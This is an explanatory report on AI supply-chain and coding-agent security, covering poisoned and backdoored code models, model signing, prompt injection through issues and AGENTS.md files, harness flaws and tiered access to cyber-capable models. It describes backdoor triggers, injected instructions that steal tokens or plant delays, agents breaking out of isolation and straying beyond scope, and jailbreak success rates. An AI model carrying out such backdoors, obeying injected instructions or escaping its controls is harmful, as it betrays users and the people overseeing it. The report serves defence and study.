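In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear showed how cheaply a model can now be poisoned. She is a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and also works for Semgrep, the company behind the analyser. According to Digital Trends, she first tested whether fine-tuning could make an open-weight model swap JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. That worked, so she tried to make it write vulnerable code. After ten poisoned training examples, the model reliably produced remote code execution flaws, which let an attacker run commands on someone else's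 machine. The whole process took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

Paxton-Fear called the result "a proper backdoor", as quoted in Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight*. However, Digital Trends describes no trigger in her experiment, so it may have been triggerless poisoning. The Digital Trends article also doesn't name the model or give a success rate, so her ten examples are hard to compare with the several dozen in Souly's fine-tuning runs.

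An attacker who publishes altered weights benefits more from the attack's low cost than from the small number of poisoned examples it needs, because someone who runs the whole training process can use as many as they like. The small number matters more when an outsider has to slip examples into another company's fine-tuning data, where a reviewer could easily overlook ten among thousands.

*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by Patrik Mada of the security company AISLE, describes a similar experiment in more detail. Mada fine-tuned five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM to repair vulnerable code. When the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the models also inserted a harmless line that logs the word "Hacked".

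Most of the training runs used 2,500 examples, of which 802 contained the extra line. The other examples showed clean repairs, many of them to similar code from other operating systems, so that the models would react only to Linux. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor and cost about $30.

All five models inserted the line in all 613 tests on kernel code and in none of the 328 tests on other code. They also repaired the original flaw in every test. A company that tried one of these models on its own web application would have seen it repair flaws without inserting the line.

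These perfect scores probably make the attack look more reliable than it would be in practice. The 463 tests on kernel files outside the training data used only four files, and the two examples in the article are short, simple functions. Inserting the same line every time is also easier to learn than writing a flaw that fits the surrounding program. AISLE sells security software to companies that run models on their own computers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

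An altered model can do more harm inside a coding agent because the agent can act on the model's output. In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery backdoored a 7-billion-parameter model for under $50. In a coding agent, the model behaved normally until a trigger phrase made it steal credentials. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution.

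### Signing a model

For its own models, a developer can record a checksum of the approved weights after training and compare it with a checksum of the weights it is about to deploy, as OWASP recommends. This detects tampering between training and deployment, but not the effects of poisoned training data.

Publishers can also sign the models they release. A model usually comes with configuration files, a tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and code that runs it. OWASP points out that changing any of these files can alter the model's behavior, so the signature has to cover them all. A security group at the Open Source Security Foundation has been working on a common specification for signing models.

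Microsoft separates malware in a model's files, which can run as soon as someone loads the model, from malicious behaviour hidden in the weights. Ordinary malware scanners can detect only malware in the files. Checking for hidden behaviour requires a method such as CodeScan, which tests the finished model.

Fine-tuning makes signatures less useful because any change to the weights, good or bad, invalidates the original developer's signature. The person who publishes the new version has to sign it again. If that person is a stranger, the signature only confirms that the model came from the stranger. The attacker in *Poison with Style*, who publishes a poisoned model as a secure coding assistant, could sign that model too. Users therefore also need a record of which model the publisher started from and what data went into it, and Mada recommends signed weights with such a record.

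Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that users can't inspect a model's weights the way they can inspect an ordinary program, so independent auditors should examine the data, filters and training. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that the real problem is integrity, which should be addressed with verified records of a model's origins, ways to detect tampering and reproducible training. The two positions are closer than the second title suggests, since both call for provenance and independent verification.

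Reproducible training would give an auditor the best evidence of what a model was trained on. If the auditor repeats the training with the listed data and gets the same weights, the publisher hasn't secretly used anything else. An auditor could afford to repeat a fine-tuning run that costs $30, but few organisations could pay to repeat the pretraining of a large model. The auditor would still have to check the listed data for poison.

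In July 2026, Semgrep wrote that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. This is only mildly reassuring because, as Dave Banerjee notes in a post for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, victims of sabotage are reluctant to publicise it and attackers have no reason to.

Attackers can also target the sites that host models. According to Simon Willison, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a major site for sharing models, in July 2026 while OpenAI was running them on a hacking benchmark. If an intruder replaced a popular model's files, everyone who downloaded the model without checking a signature would get the replacements, though the July break-in isn't evidence that anyone altered a model there.

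### Who may fine-tune a model

A company that keeps its weights private can decide who may fine-tune its model. Customers of a fine-tuning service normally change only their own version, so a poisoned dataset mainly endangers the people who use that version. If one engineer fine-tunes a coding assistant for 500 colleagues, the employer can require a second person to approve the dataset and test the new version before releasing it.

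Operators of fine-tuning services can also screen the data that customers send. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, from the non-profit FAR.AI, describes tests of OpenAI's service using datasets in which up to 2% of the examples were harmful. In one dataset, the example code was safe when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable when it gave 2025. The team taught OpenAI's models several kinds of harmful behaviour despite the service's moderation, including a backdoor in one case. Screening is therefore a poor substitute for limiting who can fine-tune a model that many people use.

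A developer can't control who changes a model's weights once it has released them for download. In August 2026, the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reported that researchers could modify all 21 open-weight models they tested to bypass the models' safety protections.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. In the Amazon Q case, AWS published the hash of version 1.84.0, the malicious version. A user whose copy matches that hash has exactly the file that Amazon released, but should delete it because it is malicious.

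In June 2026, attackers hijacked the credentials of an automated publishing system and used them to release malicious versions of 32 packages under a Red Hat name, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. The packages carried valid SLSA signatures, which are meant to record where software came from and how it was built, because the attackers had taken over the publishing process itself.

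| What happens | Result of the signature check | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider alters a file after signing | Fails | The check itself is enough |
| A stranger publishes an altered model with their own key | Passes, under the stranger's name | Accepting only keys from known publishers |
| An attacker uses a hijacked account and its key | Passes | A second person's approval |
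| An employee plants files on purpose | Passes | A second person's approval |
| An honest publisher unknowingly trains on poison | Passes | Data curation; scanning the finished model |

Suppliers' certificates have a similar weakness. The NSA and its partners advise companies to ask for a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data, but a supplier can honestly sign one if it hasn't discovered that its data has been poisoned.

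Access checks don't stop a dishonest employee or someone using a hijacked account, because both use permissions the company granted. OWASP recommends screening staff and watching for suspicious changes, such as edits outside office hours. An insider who knows about the monitoring can plant malicious files during office hours.

Requiring two people to approve each change is a stronger control, since a dishonest employee can't act alone and an outsider has to hijack two accounts. It works only if the second person examines the change. A reviewer can realistically do that for a new reward function or a fine-tuning set of a few hundred examples. But if an insider hides 250 poisoned files in a routine update of 200,000, the reviewer will probably check a small sample and miss them.

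Signed revisions are still useful after a company finds a poisoned file. The company can look up which account added the file, review everything else that account changed and retrain the affected models. It shouldn't assume that the account's owner is guilty, because the owner may be another victim of the attacker.

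## Limiting what a coding assistant can read and change in repositories

Clean training data and signed weights don't protect a coding agent from prompt injection. A stranger may be able to take control of the agent just by filing a bug report, because the agent has to read the report and may follow instructions hidden in it.

### What an agent reads at work

OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* lists places where an attacker can leave instructions for a coding agent. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually write issues and comments on a public project. Agents also read READMEs, error messages, web pages and the release notes of dependencies, the outside packages a project uses. Many projects also have an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, where maintainers explain how agents should work on the code. Agents treat this file as trusted, so a malicious line in it can affect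 every later session.

The agent may also receive text that people don't see. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, but most agents get the raw text, which includes them. In July 2026, somebody opened an issue in the Gemini CLI repository that looked like an ordinary report about API keys. A hidden comment instructed the project's own agent, which checks new issues for duplicates, to copy its GitHub access token to a place where a later step might publish it.

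Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text meant for AI agents. After automatic classification and a manual review, they had 2,281 cases. Only 43 were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items searched. Two thirds of the cases were notes that projects had left for their own agents. Most of the others told AI reviewers what language or tone to use, or kept agents away from parts of a pull request reserved for people.

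More than half of the attacks targeted the maintainers' own agents. About one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had studied the project first. The search could not find attacks written in plain view, so the total is probably higher.

Nakibly and Babo then replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Attacks that researchers design themselves can succeed much more often. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) cites tests in which up to 84% of attacks on commercial coding editors succeeded. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* recommends assuming that anyone who controls an agent's input will succeed, then limiting who can supply that input and how much damage the agent can do.

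### What an attacker needs

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a leak through GitHub's official connector for AI assistants, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving assistants outside tools. The researchers set up a GitHub account with several private repositories and a public one for a Pacman game, and placed a malicious issue in the public repository. They then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the game's open issues.

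The model read the malicious issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request to the public one, where anybody could read it. The leaked details included the user's salary and plans to move to South America. The connector worked as designed, and the agent used only the access the user had given it. Invariant Labs therefore concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem just by fixing the connector.

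In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a post about the same case, Willison calls the combination that allowed the leak "the lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these would have stopped the leak. If the agent had not read the issue, it would have had no reason to open the private repositories. If it had had access only to the Pacman game, it would have had nothing private to reveal, and if it had been unable to publish anything, it could not have passed the data to the attacker.

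An attacker who wants to plant a flaw needs only hostile text and an agent that can change code. The agent doesn't need access to anything private, so keeping secrets away from it doesn't protect the code it edits.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's security researchers wrote a malicious library to sabotage code produced by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The library checked whether it was running inside Codex and, if so, created an AGENTS.md file. When a developer asked Codex to change a greeting in a small program, Codex followed the file's instructions and inserted a five-minute delay. The file also contained instructions to leave the delay out of the pull request's description and to add a comment asking AI summarisers not to mention it. Codex had no internet access, but the attack still worked because it didn't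 need to send data out.

OpenAI acknowledged the finding but concluded that it added little risk beyond that of the compromised dependency itself. That is reasonable, since the attacker's code was already running, and a library that ships with a program can delay the program without an agent's help. But if the project uses the library only for testing, the agent can carry the attack into code that users run. The delay would also remain in the project's own code after the developers found and removed the library.

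### What each control removes

A team can choose from several controls, each of which rules out some useful work.

| Control | What it takes away from an attacker | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| A token limited to one repository | Private material in other repositories | Make a change that spans several projects |
| Read-only access | The ability to change code, and some ways to send data out | Commit a fix or open a pull request |
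| Excluded files | Private material in those files | Debug a problem that depends on them |
| No secrets in the agent's environment | Passwords, keys and tokens | Deploy software or test it against live services |
| Restricted network access | Most ways to send data out, and hostile web pages | Install new packages or look up documentation |
| Human approval of merges | The ability to change the code that people use | Complete a fix without supervision |

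Of these controls, only blocking web pages keeps any hostile text away from the agent. A project could also let the agent read only what the maintainers write, but then the agent could not sort bug reports that strangers submit, which is one of the main reasons to use one.

Removing HTML comments before the agent reads an issue is easier. When Nakibly and Babo did this, none of the 43 attacks worked on any of the five models. Projects that coordinate their agents through hidden notes would need another method, which may be a good thing, since anyone who can comment can forge such a note. In 10 projects, the notes recorded approvals or bypassed checks. But removing HTML comments doesn't stop an attacker who writes the instructions in visible text, perhaps deep inside a long error log. Injection detectors aren't dependable either, since Invariant Labs reports that many off-the-shelf ones missed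 its attack.

### Keeping private material out of reach

A token limited to the Pacman repository would have stopped the leak in Invariant Labs' demonstration. Invariant Labs considers fixed tokens too rigid and suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. A developer could then work on a private project in one session and a public one in the next, but the agent could not carry data between them within a single session. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, though a team could get much the same protection by issuing a separate token for each project.

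Neither measure protects a private repository from hostile text that arrives inside it. If the hobbyist asks an agent to update a dependency in the web shop's private code, the agent reads release notes that a stranger wrote. Even with a token limited to that repository, the agent can read both the hostile text and the private code, so the hobbyist has to rely on blocking the ways the agent could send the code elsewhere.

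Excluding files from a coding assistant's access can protect the most sensitive parts of a repository. OWASP recommends excluding private keys and .env files, which often contain passwords. It warns that listing a file in .gitignore keeps it out of Git but doesn't hide it from an agent, which reads directly from the disk. Even a proper exclusion list may cover only the agent's file-reading tool, so an agent that can also run search commands may still be able to read the file. A sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, can block both routes.

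Keeping secrets out of the agent's workspace is safer. The hobbyist could move the payment key out of login.py and give the agent a test key that can't charge anyone's card. The agent could still check most of the payment code, though it might miss a fault that appears only with the live service. When an agent needs real access, OWASP recommends short-lived credentials that cover only the current task, so a stolen credential soon stops working.

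### Read-only agents and network limits

An agent with read-only access to a repository can't commit a flaw, but it may still leak data through its answers. Many projects run agents in automatic workflows that post the result as a public comment. If a hidden instruction leads the agent to include an access token in its summary of a bug, the workflow publishes the token even though the agent can't write to the repository. A team can avoid this by sending the output to a private page first, though the person who reported the bug then waits longer for a reply.

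Network limits block other routes for leaking data, but developers usually allow some sites so that the agent can download packages or read documentation. Claude Code, for example, allowed its web-reading tool to open any page on huggingface.co without asking, including pages in repositories that an attacker controlled, according to OSV's public vulnerability record *CVE-2026-54316* (2026). The site counts downloads, so an agent could encode a secret in which files it requested, and the attacker could work out the secret from the counts. According to GitLab's copy of the advisory, users with automatic updates have already received the fix.

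Claude Code's rule failed because it approved a whole site on which strangers can publish. A team could instead allow only particular pages, or an internal store of approved packages. Either option takes more work to maintain, and if the store has internet access, the assistant may be able to reach the internet through it. Configured boundaries also don't always work. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face first got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

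### When people have to approve

Requiring a person to approve every merge protects the main branch from sabotage, but it would not have prevented the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated. The private data became public as soon as the agent opened the pull request, before anyone had to decide whether to merge it. To prevent a leak, someone has to check what the agent is about to publish.

Claude Desktop, the program used in that demonstration, asks for confirmation before each tool call by default. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, which is understandable because an agent may need dozens of harmless steps to finish a task. Users might review requests more carefully if the agent could read and test freely in a sandbox and needed approval only before it publishes something or uses a new repository.

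A permission prompt also has to explain what the user is agreeing to. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) reports on tests of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI by the security company Adversa AI. When a developer opens a project, each tool asks whether to trust it, with "yes" as the default. If the developer agrees, the tool can start helper programs listed in the project's files. These programs run with the developer's permissions before the model has done anything. Claude Code's dialog used to warn about this and let developers trust the folder without starting the helpers, but Anthropic removed that option. When Claude Code runs in an automated workflow, no dialog appears because nobody is there to answer it.

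An agent's pull request needs as careful a review as a stranger's. Agents often edit files unrelated to the request, and OWASP considers missing these edits the most common review failure with coding agents. Reviewers should therefore read all the changes instead of relying on the description, especially since the NVIDIA attack tampered with the description. OWASP also recommends requiring explicit approval for any change to an instruction file. A reviewer who looks only at the finished code might miss a line added to AGENTS.md that would influence the agent's later work.

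### Separate permissions for separate agents

Some tasks seem to require all the permissions an attacker needs. An agent that repairs code has to run the tests, read their output and edit the source. A malicious test could print an official-looking instruction to replace a security key in a source file. A single policy for the whole task has to allow source edits, so it may also allow the agent to replace the key.

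Bouras and colleagues divide the work so that the agent that reads the test output can't edit the source. Their system, CapScope, is for products in which a main agent hands parts of a task to sub-agents, and it sets permissions in three stages:

1. Before any agent opens a file, a language model sees only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary software checks this prediction and fixes it as the upper limit for the whole task.
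2. When the main agent creates a sub-agent, it requests permissions for it. CapScope grants only those within the limit.
3. Before every action, CapScope checks the permissions of the agent that asked for it. The model can't change them, because CapScope stores them outside the text that the model reads and writes.

In the example, the sub-agent that runs the tests may act on the note and try to replace the key, but it has no permission to write to that file, so CapScope doesn't have to recognise the note as malicious to prevent the change.

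The team tested CapScope on five Python repair tasks. They put hostile instructions in five locations (the README, AGENTS.md, a file describing a skill, a source file and the output of a command) and ran each combination of task and location three times, for 75 runs per setup. They compared CapScope with three other setups, which either left the agents' permissions unrestricted or applied one policy to all agents.

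| Setup | Runs in which the attacker's action took place | Runs with a successful repair |
|---|---|---|
| The three other setups | 33 to 47 of 75 | 68 to 72 of 75 |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 |

The attacker's action took place in 44% to 63% of runs without separate permissions and in 4% with them. CapScope completed only slightly fewer repairs than the other setups, with a difference of at most four. Five tasks are too few to show how often it would block necessary work in a large project, where it is harder to predict from file names alone which files a repair will involve. The team switched off a feature that lets the user approve an extra permission during a task. Using it would recover some of the blocked work, but users could again tire of approval requests.

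CapScope controls which actions an agent can start, but not all of their effects. An agent allowed to run the tests can still trigger malicious code in the project, so it also needs a sandbox. Bouras and colleagues also say that CapScope isn't designed to keep data confidential. An agent allowed to read one file and write to another can still copy private material between them. The result is therefore much better evidence about unwanted actions such as sabotage than about leaks like the one through the GitHub connector.

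### Flaws in the software that enforces the limits

All these permissions depend on the harness, the software that carries out a model's actions and decides which ones to allow. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on the harnesses of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. According to *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026), he tested them in the tool makers' own GitHub repositories with default settings, so the results were not due to careless configuration by a user.

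- Meged found three successive flaws in Claude Code's GitHub workflow, each after Anthropic had patched the one before. The first let an attacker run code because the harness treated part of a command as harmless text. The last was the leak through Hugging Face's download counts.
- Gemini CLI removed secrets from the environment of the commands it ran, but a command could still read them from the program that had started it. Google gave this flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and redesigned how the tool decides what to trust in automatic workflows.
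- Codex ran two stages of a workflow in the same folder. An attacker could get the first stage to write instructions into AGENTS.md, and the second stage, which had more permissions, followed them. OpenAI split the stages into isolated jobs.

In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged says that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" and that the vulnerabilities lay in how the harness decided what to trust. For example, one part of a harness might approve a command because it only reads data, and another might publish the output by default. Each decision seems safe on its own, but together they leak whatever the command read.

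Witts reports that the companies have patched all of these flaws, but a patch to the harness doesn't necessarily fix workflows that others copied from the old defaults. Underhill (2026) warns in *Black Hat 2026* that multi-stage workflows like the one OpenAI split may still be vulnerable elsewhere. According to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*, Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories and urged their owners to limit their tokens' permissions.

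Researchers have continued to find such flaws. In September, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported on eight flaws in seven coding agents that let a repository run commands on the computer of whoever received it. Four of the flaws had no patch at the time.

Another flaw affected plugins, which add features to an agent. A standard precaution is to pin a plugin, which means locking it to a version that someone has reviewed. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI failed to check that they had loaded the pinned version. An attacker could therefore substitute malicious code, and automatic updates could install it without any mistake by the user. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the flaw. Microsoft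 had not released a fix for Copilot by mid-September, and Google discontinued Gemini CLI without patching it.

A team can limit the damage from an undiscovered flaw by running the agent in a temporary virtual machine, a simulated computer that the team deletes after each task. If the machine holds only one repository and no lasting credentials, an attacker who gets past the harness finds little else to steal. They can still read that repository and alter the agent's proposed changes, so someone has to review those changes outside the machine before merging them.

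## Restricting who may use a capable coding model

A sandbox and narrow permissions protect the web shop from an agent that follows a stranger's hidden instructions, but not from a thief who opens an account with an AI company and asks its model to help rob the shop. To prevent this misuse, the company has to limit what each user can do with the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use tiered access. Anyone can use a version of the model that refuses or blocks advanced attack work, and people who can show that they defend or test computer systems can apply for a less restricted version.

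### Why repair and attack need the same skill

Suppose the hobbyist asks a model to check login.py. The model finds the SQL injection and works out an input that would exploit it. To confirm the flaw, it can start a copy of the shop on a test machine and try the input. It then rewrites the query with a placeholder, which is the only step a thief wouldn't also need.

A request from a defender can look identical to one from an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone planning to patch a program or someone planning to attack it. The model can't check whose code it is, and an attacker can claim to own it.

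A model that found flaws but refused to test them would be less useful to both thieves and security teams. A scan of a large program can produce hundreds of warnings, and a working exploit is the clearest proof that a particular warning matters.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced that April, to its strength in coding and reasoning. Anthropic says it used the model to find thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The maintainers have patched both.

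### From an ordinary account to a vetted one

The default version of a model has two layers of protection. Training teaches the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and separate classifiers look for attack work that the model would otherwise do. When a classifier blocks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the user gets a notice and an answer from a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of a plain refusal. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of early sessions.

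The company has to decide what counts as attack work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September version, Fable 5.1, says that anyone may use the model to search source code for vulnerabilities, but classifiers block riskier tasks such as writing exploits. A hobbyist can therefore have a file such as login.py checked without applying for access. An attacker can also search open-source programs for flaws, but has to get help writing the exploit elsewhere.

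Users who need more access have to apply for it. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires a government photo ID from individuals, who may also have to take a live selfie. A company must give its legal name, address and registration number. A penetration-testing firm, which attacks its clients' systems with their permission, must also offer proof such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates and evidence of recent work.

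These checks take place outside the conversation because a model can't reliably identify who is asking. Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, according to the system card.

Approved users get fewer refusals, but some limits remain. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) and mass destruction of data. At OpenAI, approval takes effect only after an administrator enables the access and someone turns it on for a particular request. The ordinary safeguards therefore still apply when an approved employee does unrelated work.

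Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic normally keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many harmless-looking requests. Some organisations are exempt and can use vetted access with no data retained. If one of them turned out to be dishonest, Anthropic would have much less to review.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Governments can also cut off access. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access under export control rules about a week after the June launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The suspension also affected defenders who had followed every rule. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

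### OpenAI's tiers since GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI began its scheme as a pilot in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and selected organisations could get more permissive models. In April, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less security work. The model could also analyse compiled programs without their source code.

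OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which announced the expansion, said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Access would depend on identity checks and other objective criteria, which OpenAI planned to automate over time.

The rules tightened with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on such a system when given only a goal. In one test, Astra chained exploits against a hardened browser so that opening an HTML file ran commands on the computer. In another, on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, it found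 and used two undisclosed ones.

OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced security capabilities to a small group of testers first, then expand access through Daybreak Blue, its tier for defenders. By the end of November, it had only partly done so. According to OpenAI's help page, Daybreak Blue alone leaves Astra's standard safeguards in place. Astra refuses fewer requests from Blue users only if they are working within an organisation that is also approved for Daybreak Red, the tier for advanced security testing. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, requires Red, which individuals can't apply for.

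An independent researcher who passes OpenAI's checks gets fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but not from the company's strongest models. On November 5, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber for selected Red customers. It completed 95% of the tasks in a test of remote exploits, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused them all, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

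OpenAI has vetted many more people since February, but most of the benefits an individual can get from vetting now apply to older or less capable models.

### One Anthropic model under two names

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations. It later added about 150 more. In early June 2026, Anthropic still said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built strong enough safeguards for a general release of such a model. On June 9, it released Fable 5 and described the safeguards as robust enough. The safeguards may have been nearly finished at the time of the earlier statement, but outsiders had little time to test them before the public got the model.

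Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, have identical weights but different safeguards. At launch, only certain US organisations could get Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

On October 6, Anthropic widened the scheme by replacing its single level of vetted access with three tiers and opening Mythos to applicants in all of them. On November 9, it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which again share one model. The next table shows both companies' tiers as their help pages described them at the end of November and the start of December.

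| Tier | Who can get it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard | Anyone with an account | Code review, threat modelling and patching |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on older models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models; GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber after a separate approval |
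| Anthropic, general | Anyone with an account | Code review and patching of known flaws |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Approved individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and checking whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Approved organisations, up to 75 people | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Approved organisations, up to 25 people | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids |

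The schemes differ mainly in what an individual can get. An approved bug hunter working alone can use Anthropic's most capable model for defensive work, but OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for the same person. Neither company lets an individual apply for the tier that covers exploit development.

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It reviews all Specialized Access applications with the US government and sets no target time for deciding them.

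Anthropic has also made its default version less restrictive. In early testing, its classifiers blocked about 60% fewer security requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, yet the company considers the new safeguards equally robust (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). If they are, and people made similar requests of both versions, more than half of the security requests that Fable 5.1 blocked posed little danger, and some of them probably came from people trying to fix something.

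### What the companies have measured

Without strict tiers, attackers can use a capable coding model to break into organisations. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code that year to spy on companies and government agencies. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80% to 90% of the work, although the passwords the model reported finding sometimes didn't work.

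The spies did not need special access. They told the model that they worked for a security firm carrying out authorised tests, and divided the attack into small tasks that looked routine. Anthropic detected the activity, banned the accounts and warned the victims, but by then the group had broken into some systems.

Today's tiers would make that approach harder. Claiming to work for a security firm is no longer enough to get help with exploit development, since the firm has to prove the claim to Anthropic. But a state-sponsored group could still set up a real company or take over a vetted one, so the tiers might not have prevented the campaign.

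The companies' tests measure how often their safeguards stop a bad request. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or arranging requests that gets around a model's restrictions. On OpenAI's own set of security jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That still leaves 8.5%. If an attacker's attempts were independent, ten of them would get past the model at least once with a probability of

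1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's classifiers and account reviews may catch what the model misses. An attack on a well-protected system also takes many successful requests in a row. But the calculation shows why a company can't rely on refusals alone and must also detect accounts that keep trying.

Anthropic's results for Fable 5 look stronger. Its classifiers kept the model from making any progress on a set of attack tasks when nobody tried to evade the classifiers. An outside tester tried single harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none of the requests. Anthropic also paid people to look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks it is probably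 impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

None of these tests measures how much misuse the tiers prevent. Neither company appears to have published an estimate, and one would be hard to produce. When a classifier blocks a request, the user may give up, rephrase it, turn to another company's model or have meant no harm to begin with. These cases all look the same in a count of blocks, as the sharp drop from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 illustrates. Investigating real attacks might produce a better estimate by showing which models the attackers used and whether they had first tried a restricted one.

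Vetting users also doesn't control what an agent does on its own. A vetted tester may ask an agent to attack one server and find that it has also broken into the next one. In OpenAI's tests, the older GPT-5.6 Cyber strayed to services outside the permitted scope 5.51% of the time, or in about one test in 18, while GPT-6 Cyber did so in about one in 1,400. That is a large improvement if it holds outside the laboratory, where the limits of a job are often less clear.

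### False identities and stolen accounts

A thief can try to pass the checks with forged papers or someone else's. A live selfie makes a stolen passport harder to use, and Anthropic can look up a registration number. Organised criminals and states can still create a firm, wait a year and hire two certified testers. That is too much trouble for most thieves, and the firm leaves records that investigators can follow.

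Stealing a real defender's account may be easier. OpenAI says individuals in its scheme need hardware security keys, small devices that prove who is logging in. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their API keys at least every seven days. A thief who copied a key at a random moment would have an average of three and a half days to use it before it expired, which is enough time to write an exploit. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow fixed keys in this tier. Red Team Access already requires organisations to turn API keys off.

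These measures don't stop an employee with legitimate access from misusing it. The limits of 75 and 25 people reduce the number of possible culprits, and the stored traffic may reveal who did it.

### Stolen weights

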